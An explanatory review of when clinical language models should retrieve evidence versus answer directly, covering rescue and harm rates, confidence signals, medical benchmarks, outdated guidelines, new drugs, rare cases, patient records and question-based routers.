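# When a clinical language model should look up evidence and when it should answer directly

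## What does a clinical system decide when it chooses to look something up?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write text from a very large body of existing text. Many clinicians ask such models medical questions. OpenEvidence, a search assistant for doctors, had 1.12 million verified US clinicians as users in September 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Developers of these assistants have to decide where the answers come from. The model can give a direct answer, which draws only on its parametric knowledge (what it can state from training alone). Or the system can search a collection of texts, called the corpus, and give the model the passages it finds before the model writes anything.

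Searching before answering is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined a model's "parametric memory" with an external memory that engineers can inspect, and replace as the world changes. A router is the rule, classifier or trained behaviour that determines whether, when and where a system retrieves. The rule it follows is the routing policy. In a simple product, the router may be one line of code that always searches.

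### One dosing question, with and without a search

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) built test questions from published safety recommendations. In one question, a 73-year-old man with chronic low back pain has a creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, of 52 mL/min, which is a moderate impairment. The question is whether he needs a lower dose of tramadol, an opioid painkiller. The relevant recommendation is to reduce the dose of immediate-release tramadol in older adults whose clearance is below 30 mL/min, so it does not apply to him.

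A model that got this case wrong reasoned that moderate kidney impairment lets tramadol accumulate, so the dose should be reduced. The general association is correct, but the reasoning omits the cut-off for reducing the dose. Training text may partly explain the problems with direct answers about drugs. *LABEL* (2026) found that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and that language models reproduce this imbalance, which is absent from the official US drug label.

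Chatbots also get real dosing questions wrong in this area. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, put three cases of antibiotic dosing in kidney failure to the free versions of six chatbots between July and September 2025. Agreement with the doses in the literature ranged from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence. Search may not explain OpenEvidence's lead, because the products differ in their models as well as in how they use sources. Perplexity, another search product, also cited only real sources, but its doses agreed with the literature 69% of the time, the same rate as Claude, which cited sources in a third of its answers. In an earlier test, *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) scored chatbot answers about 100 older patients and found that quality fell as kidney function fell,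 which suggests that poor kidney function is itself a warning sign. However, they collected the answers in October 2024, from models that vendors have since replaced.

With RAG, answering the tramadol question takes more steps. Someone has assembled a corpus in advance, perhaps of drug labels, guidelines and journal articles, and software has split each document into passages short enough to search and read. How the software splits them matters, because cutting text at a fixed length can break it mid-thought, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. Here, a cut could separate the words "below 30 mL/min" from the heading that names the drug.

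A retriever then ranks the passages against the question. Keyword search, for which BM25 is the standard method, scores each passage by which of the question's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. It reliably finds "tramadol" but misses a passage that uses "renal insufficiency" when the question uses "kidney failure". Embedding search converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, then returns the passages nearest the question. It handles paraphrase but can also return a passage about a related opioid instead of tramadol. Many systems run both methods and merge the rankings, which Tang and colleagues consider a robust default because the two methods fail in different cases.

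Finally, the system adds the top passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer. If the tramadol recommendation is among them, the model only has to compare the number 30 with 52. It may still get this wrong. A passage warning in general terms that tramadol accumulates in kidney disease would make the same mistake more likely, and the study behind the case found that errors were worst when a patient's details meant a familiar drug warning should not apply.

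### What a routing policy has to settle

The simplest policies are never to retrieve and always to retrieve. Never retrieving is fast but leaves the clinician no source to check. Always retrieving is the conventional design in medical RAG. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested this design by giving their models 16 passages for every question. A selective policy retrieves for only some questions, based on the question itself or the model's first attempt to answer it.

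Deciding whether to look something up also takes time. Many selective routers need a direct answer first to gauge how sure the model is, so the system generates that answer for every question, even if it then discards it. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) timed this step in *Know Before You Fetch* and found that it took nearly as long as answering with one retrieved passage.

A clinical system decides when to search and how much to retrieve, as well as whether to search at all. It can search once before it answers or repeatedly as it goes. Tang and colleagues describe FLARE, which writes sentence by sentence and retrieves whenever the model has low confidence in the next one, and IRCoT, which turns each step of reasoning into the next search query. In what they call agentic RAG, the model issues searches and stops when it has enough information, without following a sequence fixed by a designer. Dong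 and colleagues let their policies choose between zero, one and five passages, since each further passage adds reading time and may distract the model from an answer it already had.

The system also chooses which source to search, and in medicine this is often the choice that matters most. The tramadol question needs the cut-off from a guideline and the man's creatinine clearance from his record. A warning a regulator issued last week might be only on the live web. Kim and colleagues list recently updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's records as information that training does not supply. A router that offers only "search" or "don't search" can send a question to the medical literature when the missing fact is a laboratory result.

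Tang and colleagues observe that when a router chooses too little retrieval, the system still returns an answer, and nothing in the answer shows what is missing. Whatever the routing policy, the only way to learn whether the decision was wrong is to run the option the router did not choose.

### Rescues, harms and the best a router can do

On a test set with known answers, it is easy to run each question both with and without retrieval. A system under-retrieves when it answers directly but evidence would have corrected or completed the answer. It over-retrieves when it looks something up but the direct answer would have been at least as good. Two rates measure how much this choice matters. The rescue rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly without retrieval and correctly with it. The harm rate is the share it answers correctly without retrieval and wrongly with it.

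An invented example shows how these fit together. A model answers 1,000 questions twice, once directly and once with retrieval:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right directly | 650 | 50 (harmed) | 700 |
| Wrong directly | 60 (rescued) | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 710 | 290 | 1,000 |

An answer that is right with retrieval either was right already and survived, or was wrong and got rescued. The survivors are the direct successes minus the harms, which gives

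accuracy with constant retrieval = direct accuracy + rescue rate − harm rate,

or 70% + 6% − 5% = 71%. The gain of one point looks like a reason not to bother. Underneath it, retrieval has changed the outcome on 110 questions.

A perfect router would retrieve for the 60 rescuable questions and answer the 50 vulnerable ones directly. It would be right whenever either path is right, so its score would be direct accuracy plus the rescue rate, here 760 questions. No router can do better, because the remaining 240 are wrong on both paths and need a better model, retriever or corpus. A router that chooses at random gets half the rescues and half the harms and scores about 705, which is worse than always retrieving. Real routers can do better or worse than that. One that retrieves for 45 of the rescuable questions and 10 of the vulnerable ones scores 735. One that retrieves for 15 and 30 scores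 685, which is worse than answering every question directly.

Dong and colleagues prove that perfect routing beats the better of the two fixed policies by exactly the smaller of the rescue and harm rates. Always retrieving is therefore close to perfect routing if retrieval almost never harms, and never retrieving is close if retrieval almost never rescues. They measured these rates on general trivia, not medicine, and found that they can differ widely between set-ups. One model's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 84.1% when it was given five passages from small pools that usually held the answer. Retrieval rescued 33.7% of its answers and harmed 3.7%, so a perfect router could have added only 3.7 points over always retrieving. A larger model that searched millions of Wikipedia passages fell from 68.2% to 61.6%. Retrieval rescued 9.2% of its answers and harmed 15.8%, and a perfect router would have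 reached 77.4%.

These rates are cruder than the definitions of under- and over-retrieval because they record only whether an answer is right or wrong. They don't count it as an improvement when evidence makes an answer more complete or gives it a source, and they count a fatal overdose the same as a forgotten eponym unless someone weights the harms by severity. Random variation also affects the rates. When Hambrick and colleagues repeated a prompt word for word, the same chatbot often recommended a different dose, so comparing a single run with retrieval to a single run without it will count some random changes as rescues and harms. Dong and colleagues guarded against this by having the model always choose its most probable next word.

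### Calibration and AUROC

Most selective routers use a confidence signal, which is any number used to indicate how sure the model is. Examples include the probability the model assigns to its answer, the agreement between several attempts, and a rating it states in words. Researchers judge these signals by two standards that are easy to confuse.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the signal ranks the answers. It is the probability that a random correct answer ranks above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gets two answers right, with confidence of 90% and 60%, and two wrong,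 with 70% and 30%. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A model can do perfectly on either calibration or AUROC and badly on the other. If the model reports 70% confidence on each of the invented 1,000 questions, its calibration is perfect, because 700 of its direct answers are right. But its AUROC is 0.5, and a router can't use the confidence scores to choose which questions to look up. If the model instead reports 99% on all the right answers and 98% on all the wrong ones, its calibration is dreadful, and a clinician who saw "98%" beside a wrong dose would be badly misled. But its AUROC is 1, and a router with its threshold at 98.5% would retrieve for exactly the 300 wrong answers and score the full 760.

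For a router that uses a threshold tuned on sample questions, therefore, only the order of the confidence scores matters. Dong and colleagues confirmed this by recalibrating their scores, which changed no retrieval decision in any of the 50 combinations they checked. Calibration becomes important when a person reads the score or a rule compares it with a fixed cost. The literature sometimes confuses calibration with ranking. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes confidence as "well calibrated" based on its AUROC, which measures ranking.

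What the signal is supposed to rank also matters. She et al. compute AUROC for telling right direct answers from wrong ones. Dong et al. also compute it for telling rescues from harms, which is closer to the router's task. An imperfect signal might have a respectable AUROC for correctness because it picks out many of the 240 questions that the model gets wrong with or without lookup, yet hardly separate the 60 rescues from the 50 harms.

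### The tests behind the numbers

Six medical tests supply much of the evidence on routing and retrieval. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of the first two and of the harder test it introduces.

- MedQA: 1,273 four-option questions, in its US test set, in the style of the American medical licensing exam.
- MedMCQA: 4,183 exam questions in its development set, over a wider range of subjects than MedQA, including the basic sciences, as *MedPRMBench* (2026) notes.
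- MedXpertQA: 2,450 text questions with ten options each, from licensing and specialty board exams, after its makers removed those that AI models or human test-takers found easy.
- MMLU-Pro: a broad test of academic knowledge, from which She and colleagues took 500 health and biology questions with three to ten options.
- JAMA Clinical Challenge: published clinical cases, of which Kim and colleagues used 1,278 from eight specialties.
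- HealthBench: 5,000 conversations between a model and a lay user or health professional, in which graders mark the next reply for accuracy, completeness and fit to the context. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a harder subset of 1,000.

The best models now answer nearly all MedQA questions correctly. The top score in *From Small to Large* (2026) was 94.7%, compared with 60.2% for Codex, an OpenAI model, in 2022. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The five recent models that She and colleagues compared scored between 87% and 96% on MedQA without retrieval, but between 31% and 58% on MedXpertQA.

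The accuracy identity explains why this gap matters for judging retrieval. Retrieval can raise accuracy only by correcting answers the model would otherwise get wrong, so if a model scores 95% answering directly, retrieval can add at most five points but could subtract up to 95. We should therefore expect retrieval to leave a strong model's MedQA score flat or lower it, even if it helps considerably on harder questions. Kim and colleagues stress that the case for looking things up is strongest when the answer depends on a hospital's own protocol or a very recent guideline, which is rarely true of exam questions.

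## When does looking up evidence improve a medical answer, and when does it make it worse?

Retrieval improves an answer when the search finds a fact the model could not have stated from training, and the model uses it. Either step can fail, and an exam score doesn't show which one failed. Kim and colleagues had medical experts follow the evidence from the search to the finished answer.

The researchers used 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation service and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 responses. For each question, the researchers listed the individual facts that an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in all. Nine medical students checked every retrieved passage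 against these facts and traced the models' references. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the responses were true and complete, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. Together, the two groups made 80,482 judgements.

### What the search found and what the models cited

The system searched a corpus of PubMed articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and gave the models the top 16 passages. Only 21.8% of these passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions none did. On average, the 16 passages for a question together covered 40.7% of its required facts. Coverage was 53.6% for the patients' questions but 27.8% for the exam questions, which describe a case and ask for a diagnosis or the next step. The retriever ranked passages by their similarity to the question, but the facts that separate one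 diagnosis from another may be in a text that isn't similar to the case.

The models then made poor use of the passages they received. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages and Llama 27.4%, and more than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. In addition, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched none of the 16 passages. The researchers looked up a sample of these unmatched references by hand and could not verify that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed, which suggests that a model can invent sources even when the prompt contains real ones.

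GPT-4o's answers became less accurate with retrieval. The share of its responses with no false statements fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements that were factual fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. GPT-4o's six-point drop is a rough figure, because it reflects a net change of 12 responses out of 200 and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as factual. But there is no sign that conventional retrieval made either model more accurate on these questions.

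### How retrieval can push facts out of an answer

Responses also lost required facts, and the loss depended on what the search found. The table shows the share of required facts that appeared in the responses, counting a partly stated fact as half.

| Evidence for the required fact | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with retrieval | Llama, direct | Llama, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
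| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

Retrieval made the answers more complete when the search found the evidence and the model cited it. When the search missed the evidence, Llama's score dropped by more than seven points, so it was leaving out facts that it had stated without retrieval. A likely explanation is that the model writes about what is in the passages and neglects the rest. The gap between cited and uncited evidence is harder to interpret, because a response that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it, whether or not the passage led the model to mention it.

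Irrelevant passages can also add errors. Llama's statements were true 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. In one response, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study of how the body absorbs and clears the drug, which used a 400 mg dose but did not examine which dose was safe. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer. Most readers would notice that mistake, but the ibuprofen error is harder to catch because the dose is plausible and the citation is real.

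### Why better searching helps weak models more than strong ones

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both the missing evidence and the irrelevant passages. To find more of the required facts, they used query reformulation, in which the model first answers the question directly and the system then searches with the model's reasoning and answer instead of the question. This makes the search more likely to reach texts about the disease, because a case description may never name it but the model's reasoning usually does.

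A copy of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the experts' verdicts on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages, filtered out irrelevant passages. It accepted or rejected each of the top 256 passages, and if it rejected all of them, the model answered without any. The filter therefore also acts as a simple router, since it determines after the search whether the model answers with evidence.

They tested the improved pipeline on 2,374 questions from five exam benchmarks and on the 1,278 JAMA cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

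| Model | Exams, direct | Exams, conventional retrieval | Exams, improved retrieval | JAMA, direct | JAMA, conventional retrieval | JAMA, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

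Conventional retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score on the JAMA cases by 5.0 points. The other three models also scored slightly lower with it, but those drops could be due to chance. On the exam questions, improved retrieval beat conventional retrieval for all nine models tested. Its advantage over direct answers generally shrank as the models got stronger, from 6.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.5 for GPT-4o. The two highest scorers, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did best without retrieval.

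GPT-5.4's harm rate on the JAMA cases exceeded its rescue rate by five points. Retrieval could rescue few answers because the model was already right 85.4% of the time without it. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned much of what common medical corpora contain. A passage that repeats this knowledge adds little, but a misleading one can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. The improved pipeline removed most of this harm. GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower on the exam questions with retrieval than without it, but chance could explain that difference, so good retrieval may make no difference to the model on questions like these.

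The effect of retrieval depends on the type of question as well as the strength of the model. With conventional retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B gained 9.2 points on MedMCQA but lost 3.6 on MedQA. This may be because more MedMCQA questions are about isolated facts, which a textbook passage can supply, whereas a typical MedQA question describes a patient and requires several steps of reasoning.

Query reformulation can also carry the model's mistakes into the search. In one child's case, the model initially favoured parvovirus B19, a common childhood infection. The system searched for parvovirus and found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection transmitted by ticks. The technique works well when the model is already close to the answer, but if its first idea is wrong, the search may return only material about the wrong disease.

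The experts' review of 27 JAMA cases fits this pattern. Improved retrieval raised the share of relevant passages among the top eight from 41.7% to 53.7%, but it left six cases with no relevant passage, compared with five under conventional retrieval.

Kim and colleagues also tested the pipeline on notes from 2,019 real dermatology consultations. Compared with no retrieval, improved retrieval added 10.5 percentage points to the share of consultations in which Llama-3.1-8B ranked a documented diagnosis first. However, dermatologists who reviewed 40 of the cases found that the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether it used improved retrieval, conventional retrieval or none.

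### Which questions need outside evidence?

Exam questions and published cases mostly test established knowledge. Kim and colleagues expect retrieval to be most valuable when it supplies something a model lacks, can't reliably recall or tends to confuse. In medicine, that points to five types of question:

- **Current guidelines.** The right answer changes when a professional society revises its advice, but the old version remains in the training text.
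- **Newly approved drugs**, and new uses of existing ones. There may have been little or no text about them when the developers trained the model.
- **Rare cases that no guideline covers.** The only relevant experience may be in a single case report.
- **Local protocols.** A hospital's first choice of antibiotic for sepsis may not be in any public document.
- **The patient's own record.** Medical literature cannot supply this patient's latest potassium result.

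### Guidelines that have changed

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep up with revised guidelines. It used 721 multiple-choice questions on points that had changed between successive versions of the same guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time.

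Accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cut-off. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training text than older ones because other authors have had less time to cite them. If so, a router that retrieves only for guidance issued after the cut-off will miss many questions that need retrieval. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) offers similar evidence from 512 medical questions whose accepted answer has changed. The most up-to-date model, Llama 3.3, scored only 7.4 points higher against the new answers than against the old ones.

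Retrieval can help a great deal if the system has the right guideline. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions written from the German guideline on oral cancer, with and without access to the guideline. The retrieval system merged keyword and embedding results, used another model to reorder them, and supplied the top five passages. It found the right part of the guideline 92% of the time.

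The language model Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each answer with the guideline, without information on whether the answering model had used retrieval. With retrieval, the share of answers containing a fabricated or contradictory claim fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the accuracy gain came from the weaker models. Mistral Small 3.2 improved by 0.94 points, while GPT-5 improved by 0.30, which could be chance. The share of GPT-5's answers with such claims still fell from 28% to 4%. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 0.64 points, a gain too large to attribute to chance.

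These figures call for caution because the human experts who rated the answers could tell which ones had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, even though the researchers had removed the citations. The automated judge agreed closely with these experts and may share their bias. The measured rate of fabrication also depends heavily on who reviews the answers. In an earlier round, expert reviewers found fabricated or false claims in only 1.3% to 10.0% of the direct answers from four of the models, and in 7.3% of the answers from a version of GPT-5 with the guideline attached.

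Retrieval helped much more here than in Kim and colleagues' tests because the search was easier. Vollmer and colleagues' corpus was a single 156-page document, and they had written the questions from it, so the search had little room to go wrong. Kim and colleagues' system had to choose from tens of millions of passages, and those it chose covered less than half of the required facts. Vollmer and colleagues say it is unsurprising that a model scores higher on questions about a guideline when it can read that guideline.

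A search can fail even when a small corpus contains the answers. For *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) wrote 85 questions on two German guidelines, one for acute stroke and one for narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck. Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6%. But across the four models that used retrieval, 80% of the remaining wrong answers came from retrieval faults. Some searches failed to distinguish carotid surgery from stenting, and some tables became unreadable when the software split up the documents. Newer models would probably reason better from the same passages, but they could not recover figures that the software had lost.

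Wider searches have given mixed results on guideline questions. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to two systems that let it search the literature as it worked. One raised its accuracy by 5.6 points and the other lowered it by 3.15. In one failure they examined, the system found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that conflicted with it, and the researchers blame that conflict for the wrong answer.

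A model can also apply new guidance only in part, even when the guidance is in its prompt. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and the updated text for 1,709 revisions, and GPT-5 graded the results. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised that the advice had changed in 98.0% of its answers, but only 77.9% included the whole change. A smaller model often left out an essential condition, misstated the strength of the recommendation, or applied it to the wrong group of patients. Many of the incomplete answers would do no harm, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct.

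### New drugs and the limits of retraining

For a newly approved drug, a model may have no earlier answer to fall back on. Kim and colleagues cite *Limitations of Learning New and Updated Medical Knowledge*, a 2025 study by Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and James Zou in the journal *NEJM AI*, in which language models had difficulty answering questions about such drugs. The study was about the main alternative to retrieval, fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, in this case on the new facts.

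The same researchers had tested this approach the year before in *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). They collected 125 real changes in medical guidance, such as the US approval of pitolisant, a narcolepsy drug previously approved only for adults, for children aged six and over. They trained five models on a sample of the changes through OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services, then tested whether the models could apply them. The pitolisant question involved a seven-year-old patient for whom other treatments had not worked. The models correctly answered an average of 19% of questions like this across the medical updates and similar changes to computer code.

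The models and services date from 2024, and later ones may learn better. Retrieval avoids the problem because a developer only has to add the new drug label to the corpus. But the router still has to send the question to retrieval, and a model trained before a drug was approved for children may give the old age limit with no sign of doubt.

### Cases that no guideline covers

Doctors whose patient falls outside the guidelines sometimes look for a published report of a similar case. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, built a test of this situation called OGCaReBench. They collected 53,617 case reports and looked for recent ones with few citations, reasoning that these still described something rare. GPT-5.2 turned a sample of the reports into questions. Each question describes the patient up to the decision, explains why the standard options are unavailable, and asks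 for the next step. Another model then changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses, so the case no longer matched the report exactly. Eight physicians checked the results and kept 639 questions.

Models had to answer in their own words. Without retrieval, GPT-5.2 got 56.0% right, and the best of three models specialised for medicine got 42.1%. With retrieved case reports in the prompt, GPT-5.2 reached about 82%. Kim and colleagues found no gain from retrieval on exam questions for a model of similar strength, so the questions appear to matter more than the model here. Most of the 15 retrievers ranked the right report first less than half the time, but supplying several reports helped make up for this.

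The test probably overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the corpus contained the report behind every question. A real patient with a rare problem may have no close match in the literature. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, took the test and graded the answers, although physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of its grades. The "correct" answer is what one medical team did for one patient, which may not be the best treatment for another.

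Models made mistakes even when Lee and colleagues gave them the exact report. For GPT-5.2 and three other leading general-purpose models, more than 40% of these errors came from answering a different question from the one asked, for example by adding later steps or further treatments to the one the report supported. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which ran its own research using the case reports, scored 53.5%, well below the best models with a simple search that ran once.

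### Local protocols and the patient's own record

There is much less evidence about local protocols, because benchmarks rarely cover them. The argument for retrieval is still strong, since a model that has never seen a hospital's protocol can only guess from what other hospitals do. If the hospital uses a different antibiotic because of resistance among its own patients, the guess could be good general medicine but wrong for that hospital.

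Patient records pose a different problem because the facts are often there but hard to find. A record can run to hundreds of notes, too many to fit in a prompt or too expensive to include in full, so a system usually searches for the relevant parts. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that the facts these searches miss will limit clinical tools more than hallucinations will.

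An answer drawn from a patient's record can contain two kinds of error. In a precision error, the answer includes something that the record does not support, such as an invented diagnosis. In a recall error, it leaves out something important that the record does contain, such as a drug allergy in an old letter. A tool can help clinicians catch precision errors by linking each claim to its source, although many users don't check the links. These links don't reveal recall errors, because an omitted fact has no link. To check fully for omissions, a clinician has to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

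Roberts and colleagues also expect omissions to persist longer. Language models have improved quickly, while most search systems still rely mainly on keyword matching or embeddings. A basic system from the 1960s won the first round of a 2020 competition to search COVID-19 research, though more modern methods did better by the third round, once there was data to tune them. Progress is also hard to measure, because nobody can be sure what a search missed without reading everything it could have returned.

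Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no large study of the effect of recall errors in clinical tools. Their evidence about awareness of the problem comes from interviews with eight clinicians. All eight raised hallucination as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer mentioned them. Kim and colleagues' results support part of Roberts and colleagues' argument, because answers lost required facts when the search failed to find them, but those searches covered medical literature and not patient records.

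Longer prompts could weaken the argument by letting models read more of the record directly. Roberts and colleagues accept this but expect records to keep growing as hospitals share more data. A stronger objection is that good retrieval does not guarantee a complete answer. Zeng and colleagues found that models omitted parts of a recommendation they had just received, and Lee and colleagues saw errors even when the prompt contained the right case report. Roberts and colleagues count such omissions as recall errors, but a better search engine would not fix them.

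A model may be able to answer a general question about potassium from training, so a router's decision to search the literature depends on whether searching is likely to help. But if the question is what this patient's potassium was yesterday, and the value is not already in the prompt, the model can only guess unless it looks in the patient's record.

### Why exams understate the value of retrieval

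Most exam questions don't require outside evidence. They test settled knowledge that textbooks and websites repeat many times, so a strong model has often learned the answer. They also include everything relevant about the patient, so there is no record to search. Retrieval therefore has little chance to improve answers on such a test.

High exam scores can therefore be misleading about what a model can do alone. Vollmer and colleagues note that earlier studies reported scores of 85–90% for GPT-4 on US licensing questions, whereas in their own study, models without the oral cancer guideline averaged between 2.5 and 2.9 out of 5 in the experts' first round of ratings. The models and scoring differ, so the results can't be compared precisely. But many of the guideline questions asked for the strength of a particular recommendation or the evidence behind it, and a model can know a lot of medicine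 without being able to state either.

Multiple-choice scores also miss much of the benefit and harm that retrieval can bring, since a model that picks the right letter loses no marks for leaving out a warning. On the full set of 308 exam-style questions from which Kim and colleagues drew their sample, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed with retrieval, going from 71.1% to 70.5%. But in the 200 responses that experts examined in detail, the share free of false statements fell by six percentage points.

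An overall score can also hide differences between types of question. *LABEL* points out that existing tests of medical RAG do not separate questions about when to use a drug from questions about when to avoid it, and do not check whether the retrieved text states the answer. A system could get better at the questions about using a drug and worse at those about avoiding it without any change in its overall score.

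Tests built from a known guideline or case report have the opposite bias, because the researchers have made sure the answer is in the corpus. The gains in the oral cancer and rare-case studies show what retrieval can do when the right document is available. In practice, there may be no document that answers a clinician's question, or it may be in a system the tool cannot search.

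## Can a system tell from the question alone whether it needs evidence?

The routers that need the least compute use only the question. They choose a route before the model writes anything, so they avoid the delay of generating a direct answer first. But they have no draft answer or confidence signal to use, so they work only if the wording of a question shows whether the model can answer it without looking up evidence.

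### Learning from which route worked

*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) uses a small language model to sort each question into one of three routes: answer directly, search once, or search repeatedly while reasoning. Repeated searching is for "multi-hop" questions, where the system has to find one fact before it can look up the next. Later researchers have often copied this design or compared their own with it.

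No dataset recorded which questions needed which route, so the researchers made their own labels. They ran all three routes (answering directly, searching once and searching repeatedly) on sample questions from six general-knowledge datasets. They labelled each question with the simplest route that got it right, so a correct direct answer meant "no retrieval" even if searching also worked. If all three routes failed, they labelled questions from single-fact datasets as needing one search and questions from multi-hop datasets as needing repeated searches.

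With GPT-3.5 writing the answers, the router got 49.0% of questions right, compared with 44.3% for always answering directly, 45.3% for always searching once, and 49.7% for always searching repeatedly. The router nearly matched the accuracy of repeated searching in less than half the time. But a perfect choice among the three routes would have scored 58.6%, so the router missed most of the possible gain in accuracy.

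This is because the classifier often chose the wrong route. With FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller answering model, it picked the labelled route 54.5% of the time. It chose no search for only 30.5% of the questions the model could answer directly, and sent the rest to a search they didn't need. It made the opposite error less often, choosing no search for about 10% of the questions that needed one search.

### Why the labels go stale

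A "no retrieval" label means that one particular model answered the question correctly without searching. On the same datasets, FLAN-T5-XL did this for 16.0% of questions and GPT-3.5 for 44.3%. Labels made with FLAN-T5-XL would therefore send GPT-3.5 to search on at least 28% of the questions when it didn't need to. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) raises the same objection, that a classifier's decisions may not match the abilities of a different answering model. Each time the model changes, a developer has to rerun every route to update the labels and then retrain the router.

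Training doesn't always produce a useful router. Kim, Park and Han (2026) report in *Hi-Q* that, in tests on multi-hop questions, learned routing from the question alone ended up making the same choice for nearly every question. Questions of one kind may well need the same route, but a router that almost always makes the same choice adds little.

A large language model can also do the sorting. *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition* (2026) describes a system that prompts one to judge whether a question needs more than one web search. The team first trained a conventional classifier on 175,850 questions, but chose the prompted model because it expected a language model to handle unfamiliar questions better and could change the criteria by editing the prompt. This avoids the stale labels, but the model is still judging how complicated a question is, and it may lack the answer to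 a simple one.

### Judging a question by its subject

Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tried to predict the need for retrieval without consulting the answering model at all. They used 27 features in seven groups:

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Graph | How many facts the database Wikidata holds about the question's subjects |
| Popularity | Views of the subjects' Wikipedia pages over the past year |
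| Frequency | How often the subjects appear in a large collection of text, and how rare the question's rarest phrase is |
| Knowledgability | The model's own rating, collected in advance, of how well it knows each subject |
| Question type | Whether the question asks for a count, a comparison, a yes or no, and so on |
| Complexity | Whether the answer takes one step or several |
| Context relevance | How relevant the retrieved passages are, and how long |

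Two of the groups depend on more than the question alone. Context relevance requires a search before the router can decide whether to search. The knowledgability ratings come from the answering model, so they must be collected again when that model changes.

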